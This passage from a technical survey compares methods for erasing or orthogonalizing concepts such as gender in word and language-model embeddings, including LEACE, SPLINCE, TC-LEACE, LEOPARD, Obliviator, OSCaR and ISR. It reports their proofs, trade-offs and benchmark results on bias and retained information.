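| BERT | None | 0.620 | 77.74 |
| BERT | Conceptor | 0.311 | 79.51 |
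| BERT | CI-BERT | 0.280 | 76.71 |
| BERT | INLP | 0.204 | 76.76 |
| BERT-large | None | 0.332 | 78.81 |
| BERT-large | Conceptor | 0.207 | 78.86 |
| GPT-2 | None | 0.285 | 73.01 |
| GPT-2 | Conceptor | 0.095 | 72.90 |
| GPT-2 Large | None | 0.812 | 75.84 |
| GPT-2 Large | Conceptor | 0.639 | 75.89 |
| GPT-J | None | 0.940 | 78.22 |
| GPT-J | Conceptor | 0.833 | 78.06 |

The finished-embedding version halved BERT's SEAT score without lowering its GLUE score. The results for BERT and GPT-2 somewhat overstate the method's effect, because Yifei and colleagues chose the text and word lists that gave the best SEAT scores. With default settings, the SEAT score fell by 21% in GPT-2 Large and 11% in GPT-J.

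The results were less favourable on WinoBias, a pronoun test. The conceptor reduced the gap in F1 between male and female pronouns from 38.3 to 22.3 points. But it increased the gap between sentences that fit a stereotype and those that contradict it from 11.2 to 27.0, so by this measure BERT relied more on stereotypes.

CI-BERT reduced both gaps, to 17.0 and 4.1 points, but its score on GLUE, a test of language ability, was 1.03 points below that of the original BERT. The gap between the sexes narrowed partly because CI-BERT did worse on male pronouns. In stereotypical sentences, F1 rose from 31.8 to 57.6 for female pronouns but fell from 66.4 to 41.0 for male ones.

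Most of the reduction in CI-BERT's SEAT score came from the conceptors rather than the extra training. Inserting the conceptors without the extra training gave a score of 0.336, while putting the newly trained weights into an ordinary BERT gave 0.592. Training for longer made the bias fluctuate and rise again, perhaps because the model relearned the bias from the text.

### LEACE and linear guardedness

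INLP may remove hundreds of directions, but preventing linear classifiers from predicting a concept requires removing far fewer. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved this in *LEACE* using linear guardedness, which means that no linear classifier can predict the concept better than a constant guess. This holds exactly when all groups have the same mean vector or, equivalently, when every coordinate of the embeddings has zero covariance with the concept.

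The proof uses the fact that a linear classifier's average score for a group equals its score at the group's mean. If the loss is convex, as cross-entropy is, replacing every vector with its group's mean therefore cannot raise the classifier's expected loss. When all groups have the same mean, the classifier gives every replaced vector the same score, so it cannot do better than a constant guess on the original vectors.

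With two groups, deleting the single direction between their means is therefore enough. DensRay also deletes this direction when the groups are of equal size, which may be one reason it barely changed BERT's perplexity and GLUE scores. The guarantee applies only to the data used to compute the means, and the means will be slightly different for new words or sentences.

Of the many linear maps that make the means equal, Least-squares Concept Erasure (LEACE) changes the vectors least on average. Suppose embeddings have two coordinates, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.8. The averages for men and women differ only on the first coordinate. Orthogonal projection sets the first coordinate to zero, so (1, 1) becomes (0, 1). LEACE instead sets it to 0.8 times the second coordinate, which is the best linear estimate of its value, so (1, 1) becomes (0.8,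 1).

Both results have equal means for men and women, because the second coordinate does. But the average squared change is 1 for the orthogonal projection and only 0.36 for LEACE. In general, the formula is:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the overall mean. W whitens the data by rescaling and rotating them so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. P projects onto the directions that covary with the concept, and W⁺ reverses the whitening.

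LEACE is an oblique projection, so the part it subtracts need not be orthogonal to what remains. It can move the vectors to a subspace that lies closer to the data than the orthogonal complement does. Ravfogel and colleagues had argued that orthogonal projection does the least harm because it gives the nearest point in the orthogonal complement. That argument assumes the vectors must end up in that complement.

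### Why useful information disappears too

LEACE minimises the average change, but it doesn't protect any particular direction. Suppose v is the direction to remove and u is a useful one, both unit vectors with cosine ρ between them. Removing v by orthogonal projection leaves u − ρv, whose squared length is 1 − ρ². If ρ is 0.9, only 19% of u's squared length remains.

An oblique map can delete v and keep u whole. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, showed in September 2026 that such a map must amplify some inputs by at least:

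1 / √(1 − ρ²)

The remainder u − ρv shows why. With ρ = 0.9, its length is √0.19, or about 0.436. The map leaves u unchanged and sends v to zero, so it sends u − 0.9v to u, which has length 1 and is therefore about 2.29 times as long.

| Cosine between u and v | Squared length of u left by orthogonal removal | Minimum amplification if u stays whole |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 1.15 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 2.29 |
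| 0.99 | 2% | 7.09 |
| 1 | 0% | Impossible |

The amplification affects everything along that vector, including noise and unrelated information. This matters less if few embeddings extend far in the worst direction.

Samanta and colleagues tested a case where two features cannot be separated. In 30 small networks that compress 16 artificial features into four dimensions, features A and B pointed in exactly opposite directions. Removing B's direction reduced detection of B to chance, but more than doubled the error in reconstructing A, from 0.0203 to 0.0457. LEACE raised the error almost as much, to 0.0440. Two concepts in BERT are unlikely to overlap completely, but the formula shows that even a cosine of 0.9 makes them hard to separate.

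### SPLINCE

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, added protection for a chosen task to LEACE. Earlier methods with a similar aim, such as OSCaR, gave up linear guardedness to keep more information. Holstege and colleagues' method, SPLINCE, requires a matrix P that meets two conditions:

P × Cov(x, z) = 0

P × Cov(x, y) = Cov(x, y)

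Here z is the concept to remove, such as gender, and y is the task, such as predicting professions. The first condition gives linear guardedness, and the second preserves the covariance between the embeddings and the task. Among the matrices that meet both conditions, SPLINCE uses the one that changes the embeddings least.

When z and y are both binary, these conditions are equivalent to deleting v and keeping u, so the amplification bound applies. If the cosine between the gender and profession directions is 0.9, SPLINCE must make some inputs at least 2.29 times as long.

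Holstege and colleagues also proved that their method, SPLINCE, leads to the same predictions as LEACE if researchers retrain a linear classifier on the altered embeddings without penalising large weights. Both methods delete the same directions, so the classifier can undo any difference in how they arrange the rest. SPLINCE can improve on LEACE only when the classifier is penalised for large weights or when the layers that use the embeddings stay fixed, as they usually do in a language model.

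To test SPLINCE with such a penalty, Holstege and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to recognise professors from biographies, and varied the strength of the association between being a professor and being male in the training data. The test data had no such association. As the association in training grew stronger, SPLINCE increasingly outperformed LEACE and SAL, an orthogonal method, in both overall accuracy and the accuracy of the lowest-scoring group.

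They then tested fixed language models on prompts such as "the plumber wanted that". Each profession has a stereotype score, which is high for "plumber", and a factual score, which is high for "waiter" because the word refers to a man. The table shows the factor by which the odds of "he" rather than "she" change when a score rises by one unit. A factor of 1 means the score has no influence.

| Model | Method | Stereotype | Fact |
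|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | None | 3.59 | 15.71 |
| Llama 2 7B | SAL | 0.80 | 5.90 |
| Llama 2 7B | LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 |
| Llama 2 7B | SPLINCE | 0.79 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | None | 3.84 | 20.20 |
| Llama 2 13B | SAL | 0.84 | 4.81 |
| Llama 2 13B | LEACE | 0.88 | 16.32 |
| Llama 2 13B | SPLINCE | 0.81 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| Llama 3 8B | SAL | 0.87 | 3.50 |
| Llama 3 8B | LEACE | 0.88 | 7.68 |
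| Llama 3 8B | SPLINCE | 0.82 | 13.43 |

All three methods removed the preference for stereotypes and slightly reversed it. SPLINCE kept the most factual influence in every model, but it raised that influence by more than half in the two Llama 2 models and lowered it by 29% in Llama 3. Preserving the covariance with a task therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will use the information as it did before.

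On WinoBias, SPLINCE improved accuracy more than the other methods in two of three Llama models, especially on sentences that contradict a stereotype. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory of when SPLINCE should outperform LEACE. SPLINCE preserves task information even when this requires larger changes to the embeddings, so it can distort them. It also sometimes fails in a model's middle layers.

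### Leakage within task groups

In *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (November 2026), He, Li and colleagues raised the more basic objection that linear guardedness makes the overall means equal for men and women but can leave gender visible among people with the same profession. They call this conditional leakage. They proved that when a binary task and attribute are associated, embeddings with linear guardedness must leak in this way if they retain any linear information about the task.

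An invented example shows why. Suppose that 80% of men in a dataset are professors and 20% are nurses, while the reverse is true of women. An ideal score gives every professor 1 and every nurse 0, so gender makes no difference within either profession. But men then average 0.8 and women 0.2, which violates linear guardedness. To make the averages equal and keep a gap of 1 between the professions for each sex, the scores have to shift:

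| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Professors | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Nurses | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The averages now match, but women score 0.6 higher than men in the same profession. Anyone who knows a person's profession can use this difference to infer their gender.

The proof applies to SPLINCE directly, because SPLINCE preserves linear task information by design. It also applies to LEACE whenever any such information survives. Ravfogel and colleagues noticed the problem in 2020 and warned that gender might stay predictable among nurses even if it was hidden in the dataset as a whole. In their classification experiments, they therefore trained each INLP classifier on people from a single, randomly chosen profession.

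Task-Conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), a version of LEACE by He and colleagues, instead removes the differences between the sexes within each profession, or the equivalent differences in other data. It leaves the overall difference that arises because men and women have different professions, so it no longer guarantees ordinary linear guardedness.

They tested both methods on image embeddings, not text. The main dataset had 19,237 chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide was a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. A collapsed lung appears in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. The table shows AUCs for new patients, based on embeddings from a model trained on X-rays.

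| What the classifier predicts | Classifier | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | Linear | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung | Non-linear | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube, within diagnosis groups | Linear | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Tube, within diagnosis groups | Best of both | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, all patients | Best of both | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |

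LEACE made the diagnosis much harder for a linear classifier to predict, but the tube was still fairly easy to detect within diagnosis groups. A standard audit would have missed this, because the overall AUC for the tube after LEACE was 0.804, below the 0.886 achieved from the diagnosis alone, which suggests no leakage beyond the diagnosis. TC-LEACE recovered about three quarters of the lost accuracy with about the same leakage within groups.

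Some of the leakage could come from applying the methods to patients who were not in the fitting data. To check this, He and colleagues fitted the methods on the same embeddings that they released. A linear classifier still detected the tube in the two diagnosis groups with AUCs of 0.564 and 0.530 after LEACE, compared with 0.502 and 0.483 after TC-LEACE. The leak that the proof predicts therefore occurs here but is small, and most of what remained in the main test came from non-linear information and imperfect estimates. Retrained linear classifiers gave almost the same results with SPLINCE as with LEACE, differing by at most 0.009.

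The case for TC-LEACE is weaker when the task and attribute are only loosely associated. Across 85 pairs of attributes in celebrity photographs, its advantage for linear classifiers was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Whether to use it also depends on the purpose. Leakage within professions matters most for treating men and women in the same profession equally, but TC-LEACE would be unsuitable for preventing anyone from inferring gender at all.

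### What non-linear classifiers recover

Two groups can have equal means and still differ in many other ways. Suppose women's values on a coordinate are −1 or 1, equally often, and men's are always 0. Both groups have a mean of 0, so the coordinate is useless to a linear classifier, but a classifier that squares the value can identify everyone's gender.

Real embeddings contain gender information that linear classifiers miss. After INLP had reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender from GloVe vectors to 49.3%, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a small neural network on the resulting vectors, and it predicted gender with 85.0% accuracy. A support vector machine with an RBF kernel, which is also non-linear, did no better than guessing, so one failed non-linear probe is weak evidence that the information is gone.

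He and colleagues found a similar gap in the photographs. After LEACE, linear classifiers detected the hidden attributes in new images with average AUCs of 0.538 to 0.554, depending on the model that produced the embeddings. Small neural networks scored 0.863 to 0.903. Linear methods therefore suit cases where only a linear layer will use the embeddings. The later layers of a language model are non-linear, so they may still use the information even when the embeddings are linearly guarded.

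### Non-linear erasers

To stop every classifier from predicting the group, a method must make the whole distribution of embeddings the same for each group, not only the mean. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, tried to do this with an orthogonal projection. Their method, LEOPARD, learns which dimensions to keep by minimising a distance between the projected distributions for men and women. It encourages orthogonality with the same kind of penalty that Hofmann and colleagues used, but then replaces the result with the nearest exact projection. A "cascaded" version, which first applies an orthogonal form of LEACE, usually gave better results.

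The table shows results for BERT on Bias in Bios. FaRM and KRaM are older methods that transform the embeddings with neural networks. Non-linear classifiers predicted both gender and profession.

| Method | Dimensions kept | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 768 | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| FaRM | – | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| KRaM | – | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| LEOPARD | 10 | 58.8% | 53.4% |
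| LEOPARD, cascaded | 50 | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| LEOPARD, cascaded | 150 | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| Guessing | – | 53.5% | 33.5% |

Hiding gender from these non-linear classifiers lowered profession accuracy by at least 14.5 percentage points. LEOPARD achieved its best balance only by deleting 618 of BERT's 768 dimensions. Removing a small bias subspace may be enough to hide gender from linear classifiers, but these results suggest that hiding it from non-linear ones requires removing far more. LEOPARD was less successful at removing race from tweets, where FaRM and KRaM hid race better and kept more accuracy at detecting sentiment.

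Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, argued that earlier kernel methods, like Vargas and Cotterell's, remove the concept linearly in a larger space and so protect only against classifiers that are linear in that space. Obliviator instead trains an encoder to reduce the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which sums squared covariances between non-linear functions of the embeddings and of the concept. With a suitable kernel, HSIC is zero only if the embeddings and the concept are independent.

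Minimising HSIC alone would encourage the encoder to discard everything, so Obliviator also trains it to keep information about the original embeddings and, if labels are available, the task. It works in many small steps, rearranging the new vectors after each one to make useful information easier for the next encoder to extract. Akbari and colleagues report that erasure loses less useful information in more capable language models, and attribute this to better separation between concepts.

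*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, October 2026) presents a way to remove gender from embeddings while losing less of the other information. An encoder is trained to turn each embedding into a new vector, and a decoder to rebuild the embedding from that vector and the person's gender. Since the decoder receives the gender separately, the vector does not need to contain it, and an HSIC penalty discourages the encoder from including it. The method needs gender labels but no profession labels.

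They tested it on Bias in Bios and compared it with Obliviator at similar levels of gender accuracy. The figures are approximate, and the ranges for Obliviator cover its versions with and without profession labels.

| Model | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy, Simai and colleagues | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
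| DeepSeek 7B | 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

This is a large improvement for BERT. If unaltered embeddings give about 80%, as they did for Saillenfest and Lemberger, the new method loses about 6 points when it hides gender from non-linear classifiers. INLP lost a similar amount when it hid gender from linear ones.

Simai and colleagues also proved that their method would remove gender completely and keep everything else if the decoder rebuilt the embeddings perfectly and the new vectors were independent of gender. The proof also assumes that all other information in the embeddings is independent of gender. Information about professions doesn't meet this assumption, and they acknowledge that complete removal and complete preservation are impossible when gender is entangled with other information. In simulations, small departures from independence caused only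 small losses.

An encoder's output is also better suited to a separately trained classifier than to a change inside BERT, because BERT's layers weren't trained on this new kind of vector. The decoder can return the vector to BERT's original space, but only by adding a gender back in. LEOPARD avoids this problem because its output is still a projection of the original embedding.

Better non-linear erasers will not prevent conditional leakage either. He and colleagues proved that even when embeddings are completely independent of an attribute, the attribute can still be detected within at least one of a binary task's two groups if the task is associated with the attribute and the embeddings still carry information about the task. For example, if an eraser made the embeddings independent of gender but a classifier could still use them to identify nurses, they would contain some information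 about gender among nurses, among everyone else, or both.

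## Making two concepts orthogonal instead of deleting one

Deleting gender also removes information unrelated to bias that a language model needs. The model should allow "she" to refer to a matriarch but not to a patriarch, without treating doctors as male by default. In *OSCAR*, Dev, Li and colleagues (2020) trained a model on GloVe vectors to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It assigned a 97% probability that "A matriarch sold a watch" implies "A woman sold a watch". After they projected out the gender direction, that probability fell to 16%.

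Orthogonal Subspace Correction and Rectification (OSCaR) keeps both the gender direction and the occupation direction but makes them perpendicular. It changes vectors only within the plane that the two directions span, so the other 298 dimensions of a 300-dimensional vector are unchanged.

### The graded rotation

OSCaR needs a direction v₁ that stays fixed and a direction v₂ that moves. Dev and colleagues took the gender direction from "he" and "she". For occupations, they used the leading principal component of ten words, such as "scientist", "nurse" and "banker". Their explanation of the method fixes gender and moves occupation, but their account of the experiments has it the other way round. The steps are the same in both cases:

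1. Find v₂′, the part of v₂ at right angles to v₁, and rescale it to length one. Together, v₁ and v₂′ give the plane a pair of perpendicular axes.
2. Compute each word's two coordinates in the plane, x·v₁ and x·v₂′, and set the rest of the vector aside.
3. Measure the angle θ′ between v₁ and v₂. To become perpendicular to v₁, v₂ has to turn by θ = 90° − θ′.
4. Turn each word by its own angle, which ranges from zero for words along v₁ to θ for words along v₂.
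5. Recombine the new coordinates with the rest of the vector.

The turn in step 4 depends on the angle φ between the word and v₁. For words on the same side of v₁ as v₂, it is:

turn = θ × φ / θ′, if φ is no larger than θ′

turn = θ × (180° − φ) / (180° − θ′), if φ is larger

A word on the other side turns by the same angle as the point directly opposite it. If the two directions are 60° apart, θ is 30° and the results are:

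| Angle to v₁ before | 0° | 30° | 60° | 90° | 120° | 180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn | 0° | 15° | 30° | 22.5° | 15° | 0° |
| Angle to v₁ after | 0° | 45° | 90° | 112.5° | 135° | 180° |

The 60° angle between v₁ and v₂ widens to 90°, and the remaining 120° shrinks to 90°. Unlike multiplication by an orthogonal matrix, this changes the angles between words. OSCaR moves neighbouring words by similar amounts, so a larger model that includes it can still be trained with gradient descent.

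### Testing bias and gender knowledge together

Dev and colleagues measured bias with about 1.9 million sentence pairs such as "The doctor bought a bagel" and "The woman bought a bagel". The correct answer is always "neutral", because the first sentence neither implies nor contradicts the second. To measure how much valid gender information remained, they built the Sentence Inference Retention Test (SIRT). It has about 47,000 pairs in which the first sentence implies the second ("the lady" and "the woman") and about 47,000 in which the two sentences contradict each other ("the lady" and "the man"). The table shows the percentage of correct answers on each test, and the F1 score on ordinary inference questions.

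| Vectors | Method | Neutral pairs | Implied pairs | Contradictory pairs | Ordinary F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | None | 29.6 | 96.7 | 88.8 | 87.3 |
| GloVe | Linear projection | 39.7 | 86.5 | 71.3 | 87.1 |
| GloVe | INLP | 53.9 | 79.3 | 63.4 | 85.9 |
| GloVe | OSCaR | 41.4 | 91.1 | 75.9 | 86.9 |
| RoBERTa | None | 32.1 | 98.4 | 97.7 | 90.5 |
| RoBERTa | Linear projection | 41.8 | 99.7 | 99.4 | 90.8 |
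| RoBERTa | INLP | 44.0 | 97.1 | 96.4 | 90.8 |
| RoBERTa | OSCaR | 58.8 | 99.0 | 99.7 | 90.7 |

With GloVe, OSCaR reduced bias about as much as linear projection did and kept more gender information. INLP reduced bias the most and lost the most information. The comparison slightly favours INLP, because its word lists overlap with some of the test words and OSCaR's do not. However, OSCaR lowered accuracy on contradictory pairs by 12.9 points.

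RoBERTa is a contextual model similar to BERT. Dev and colleagues altered only its input vectors, which do not yet depend on the sentence, and then trained the whole model on the inference task. OSCaR had by far the best result on neutral pairs, though the model still got 41% of them wrong. Linear projection did not reduce RoBERTa's gender information at all, probably because the later layers encode enough of it to make up for what was removed from the input vectors. The evidence against deletion therefore comes from the GloVe results.

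The data used to train the inference model had a much larger effect than any of these methods. When Dev and colleagues trained on MultiNLI, a different collection of sentence pairs, the unaltered RoBERTa model answered only 0.2% of the neutral pairs correctly, compared with about a third before. Training data matters particularly for OSCaR because it leaves gender in the vectors, so a model can relearn the connection between gender and occupation from biased data.

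### Why rotating about the origin can fail

Aboagye, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Debiasing of Vectorized Language Representations with Iterative Orthogonalization*, found that the two concepts are often not perpendicular after OSCaR. They define a concept by two opposite lists of words, and its direction as the difference between the two lists' mean vectors. For male words A, female words B, pleasant words X and unpleasant words Y:

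v₁ = μ(A) − μ(B)

v₂ = μ(X) − μ(Y)

OSCaR turns words according to their angle as seen from the origin, but these differences describe how the words lie relative to one another. Suppose v₁ and v₂ are 60° apart and all four groups lie far from the origin, at about 100° to v₁. Every word then turns by about 20°. If the turns were exactly equal, v₁ and v₂ would turn together and stay 60° apart. In practice the turns differ slightly, which changes the angle between v₁ and v₂, but not by the amount needed to make them orthogonal, and can even bring them closer together.

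Iterative Subspace Rectification (ISR) moves the centre of rotation to the middle of the four groups:

c = (μ(A) + μ(B) + μ(X) + μ(Y)) / 4

It subtracts c from every vector, applies OSCaR's graded rotation, and adds c back. Relative to c, male and female words lie on opposite sides along v₁, and pleasant and unpleasant words lie on opposite sides along v₂. The gendered words therefore hardly move, while the pleasant and unpleasant words turn by nearly the full θ. This works best if the midpoint between the male and female means is close to the midpoint between the pleasant and unpleasant means.

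After one pass the two directions are still not quite orthogonal, so ISR recomputes the four means and repeats the procedure. Two to four passes are usually enough, and ten take about four minutes on an ordinary processor. The table shows the results for gender and pleasantness in GloVe vectors.

| Passes | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WEAT, ISR | 0.610 | 0.127 | 0.010 | 0.018 | 0.025 | 0.026 |
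| WEAT, repeated OSCaR | 0.610 | 0.385 | 0.301 | 0.273 | 0.262 | 0.250 |
| Dot product, ISR | 0.029 | 0.007 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Dot product, repeated OSCaR | 0.029 | 0.128 | 0.204 | 0.340 | 0.716 | 0.667 |

ISR brings the dot product between the two concept directions to zero by the third pass. Repeated OSCaR does not converge, and its dot product ends up 23 times as large as at the start. A single pass of OSCaR lowers the WEAT score to 0.385 but makes the two directions less orthogonal, so a falling WEAT score does not show that a method has made two concepts orthogonal.

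### Words that the method has not seen

ISR's WEAT scores are less impressive than they look, because the method comes close to optimising the test itself. If all vectors have length one, every cosine in WEAT is a dot product, and the difference that WEAT measures becomes:

(μ(X) − μ(Y))·(μ(A) − μ(B)) = v₂·v₁

ISR reduces this quantity to zero. Real vectors differ in length, so the match is not exact, but the score should be very low on the words used for fitting.

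Aboagye and colleagues also tested ISR on new words. They built lists of 100 words per group and split each list in half at random. They fitted the methods to one half, computed WEAT on the other, and averaged the scores over ten splits. The last column shows ISR's score when they used the same words for fitting and testing.

| Concepts | Original | Linear projection | INLP | Repeated OSCaR | ISR | ISR, no split |
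|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, pleasantness | 0.331 | 0.033 | 0.109 | 0.087 | 0.087 | 0.009 |
| Gender, career/family | 0.908 | 0.611 | 0.184 | 0.366 | 0.373 | 0.012 |
| Gender, achievement/anxiety | 0.803 | 0.335 | 0.176 | 0.293 | 0.353 | 0.002 |
| Gender, male/female names | 1.680 | 1.307 | 0.751 | 0.579 | 1.076 | 0.007 |
| Names, pleasantness | 1.043 | 0.077 | 0.190 | 0.188 | 0.214 | 0.038 |
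| Names, career/family | 1.662 | 0.245 | 0.397 | 0.036 | 0.443 | 0.005 |
| Career/family, pleasantness | 0.890 | 0.042 | 0.109 | 0.084 | 0.035 | 0.057 |
| Career/family, achievement/anxiety | 1.534 | 0.099 | 0.154 | 0.191 | 0.383 | 0.039 |

ISR removed 99% of the association between gender and career from the words it was fitted to, but only 59% from new words. Of the seven methods compared, ISR had the lowest score on new words for only one of the eight concept pairs, repeated OSCaR for two, and older projection methods for the other five. This contradicts Aboagye and colleagues' statement that repeated OSCaR is almost always the best method where ISR is not.

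The scores varied a lot between splits. For gender and career, the standard deviation was about 0.25 for both ISR and INLP, so ten splits leave some doubt about which is better. The gap between 0.373 and 0.012 is too large to be explained by this variation. Aboagye and colleagues object that words are not interchangeable samples, and that losing half of them can change the concept itself. That is a fair point about "he" and "she", but most of the vocabulary will never be on anyone's list, so the held-out scores better show how well the method works in use.

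### Sentence vectors from pretrained models

Aboagye and colleagues measured bias in contextual models with SEAT. They fitted ISR to lists of 50 words, using Wikipedia sentences containing those words, and altered the models' final-layer vectors. The table shows the average absolute effect size on six gender tests.

| Model | None | Linear projection | INLP | Repeated OSCaR | ISR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
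| BERT | 0.620 | 0.434 | 0.204 | 1.056 | 0.190 |
| ALBERT | 0.623 | 0.352 | 0.345 | 0.356 | 0.323 |
| RoBERTa | 0.940 | 0.846 | 0.823 | 0.603 | 0.385 |
| GPT-2 | 0.113 | 0.251 | 0.119 | 0.234 | 0.138 |

ISR had the lowest score in the first three models, but its lead over INLP was large only in RoBERTa. GPT-2 initially had little measurable bias, and every method made its score slightly worse. Repeated OSCaR raised BERT's score by 70%, mostly by creating strong associations in the opposite direction.

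Aboagye and colleagues describe these results as a test on unseen words, but the 50-word lists include all eight male and all eight female terms from the standard list. Only the sentences were new for those terms, so the SEAT results are a less strict test than the split lists.

ISR did about as well as OSCaR on Dev and colleagues' inference tests with RoBERTa. ISR got 57.8% of the neutral pairs right, 100.0% of the implied pairs and 99.8% of the contradictory ones.

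### How much of each concept remains

Aboagye and colleagues introduced the Self Word Embedding Association Test (SWEAT) to measure what a method preserves. It randomly splits the male words into A₁ and A₂ and the female words into B₁ and B₂, then computes WEAT with A₁ and B₁ as the targets and A₂ and B₂ as the attributes. The score is high if male words are still closer to other male words than to female ones, and near zero if the distinction has disappeared. They averaged the score over ten splits.

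| Concept measured | Made orthogonal to | Original | Linear projection | INLP | OSCaR | ISR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Pleasantness | 1.767 | 1.269 | 0.553 | 1.587 | 1.768 |
| Pleasantness | Gender | 1.876 | 0.033 | 0.709 | 1.781 | 1.874 |
| Career/family | Gender | 1.876 | 0.353 | 0.455 | 1.772 | 1.853 |

(The two projection methods delete the measured concept and ignore the other one.)

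ISR preserved these distinctions almost perfectly. But a high SWEAT score also means that gender is as easy to detect as before, so ISR is unsuitable for stopping a classifier from inferring it. ISR can even increase the gender component of ordinary words. In another test, with gender and occupation as the two concepts, the average absolute projection of the 50,000 most frequent words on the he–she direction rose from 0.044 to 0.073. Aboagye and colleagues do not see this as a drawback, because it may reflect valid links such as the one between "grandma" and "she". But most of the 50,000 words have no gender by definition, so it is hard to attribute the whole increase to such links.

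ISR can also handle three concepts. It starts with the two that overlap least, then rotates the third away from the plane they span. With gender, pleasantness and names common in the United States or Mexico, five passes reduced the WEAT score for names and pleasantness from 1.151 to 0.142, and all three concepts kept their SWEAT scores.

The method worked less well with gendered words, gendered names and pleasantness, because the directions for gendered words and gendered names had a dot product of 0.82. Ten passes reduced this to 0.001, but also lowered the SWEAT score from 1.767 to 1.103 for gendered words and from 1.904 to 1.592 for names. ISR avoids the drawbacks of deletion only if the two concepts are already reasonably distinct. Samanta and colleagues' formula implies a similar limit for deleting one direction while keeping another.

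### Two concepts with two poles each

ISR requires two named concepts and word lists for both poles of each. This suits male and female or pleasant and unpleasant, but occupation, nationality and ethnicity have no natural opposite poles. Aboagye and colleagues tried a version that needs only one word list per concept and uses the list's leading principal component. The dot product again fell to zero, but they were unsure how to measure whether this version reduced bias or preserved information. They also found no suitable word lists for non-binary gender.

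ISR is even harder to apply to political ideology because it represents each concept by a single direction, while the subspaces that Hofmann and colleagues found on Reddit have several dimensions and no named poles. A researcher would first have to reduce one of these subspaces to an axis, such as left against right, and then choose a second concept to separate it from.

Making gender orthogonal to career and family may leave its associations with unlisted concepts, such as anger, intact. Associations with related concepts do seem to weaken. Dev and colleagues fitted OSCaR only to gender and occupations, yet the WEAT score for gender and work or home fell from 0.535 to 0.170, and the score for maths and art fell from 0.788 to 0.307. Linear projection, which does not target a second concept, reduced the scores by almost the same amounts, to 0.168 and 0.282.

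Even for listed concepts, a dot product of zero constrains only the averages. If one career word leans towards "he" by 0.3 and another leans towards "she" by 0.3, they cancel in the average, but both words are still biased.

### Evidence from newer models

There seem to be no published tests of OSCaR or ISR on the language models of 2025 and 2026, but the problem they address still exists. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that two features can be changed independently only if their directions are orthogonal. It cites a case in which steering a model towards positive sentiment also made it less likely to refuse harmful requests.

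*GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026) gives further evidence that deletion is risky. The study looked for circuits, the smallest sets of internal connections that reproduce at least 80% of a model's behaviour on a task. In Llama 3.1 8B, the circuit for guessing gender from stereotyped words such as "nurse" also fully reproduced the model's behaviour when the clue was a pronoun. Switching off the neurons most responsible for stereotypes sharply reduced the models' ability to predict factual gender, as in "woman" and "she". These results don't rule out an approach like ISR, because the same neurons can contribute to several directions.

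*A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater, 2026) raises a more serious doubt about using one direction per concept. The study looked for gender and profession subspaces in BERT vectors of biographies from Bias in Bios, using separate data to find the subspaces, train the probes and test them. A probe predicted gender with 99.3% accuracy from a direction found by logistic regression, but the rest of the space still gave 98.7%. Rotating that direction away from occupation would therefore have left plenty of gender information unmoved. The covariance between the vectors and gender gave a better direction, which for two groups is the difference between their means, as in ISR. Accuracy from the rest of the space was then 58.6%, compared with 53.5% for guessing.

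Profession is the larger problem. A probe restricted to the subspace spanned by the mean vectors of the 28 professions predicted gender with 99.2% accuracy. OSCaR and ISR would make gender perpendicular to only one direction in that subspace, so gender could still be associated with the others.

The association can also form while a model processes a sentence. In *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, An, Baumler and colleagues (2025) put 470 first names into prompts that state a person's occupation, followed by a question about whether the person is male or female. In four models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, they compared each name's position on a gender direction before and after the occupation. Names moved towards the female end after occupations such as nurse and towards the male end after ones such as comedian, and the effect was strongest for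 names that both men and women have. Altering only the input vectors, as Dev and colleagues did in RoBERTa, would probably not prevent this shift, because later layers produce it.

Simai and colleagues' non-linear method can also change gender without changing profession, by giving the decoder the opposite gender label. In tests on biographies, a classifier then predicted the new gender at least 99.45% of the time, and accuracy at predicting professions stayed within 0.6% of the original. This is close to the independence that OSCaR and ISR aim for, but the tests used classifiers and did not examine text written by a model with altered embeddings.

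## Training a model to keep its embeddings away from a bias subspace

Projection and rotation change a model's vectors but usually leave its weights unchanged, so later layers can restore what the edit removed. Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on a small amount of new data, can change every layer. CI-BERT used fine-tuning to adapt BERT to fixed conceptors. Other methods build the removal into the loss, so that the model learns to produce vectors that contain less gender information.

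### A loss with two terms

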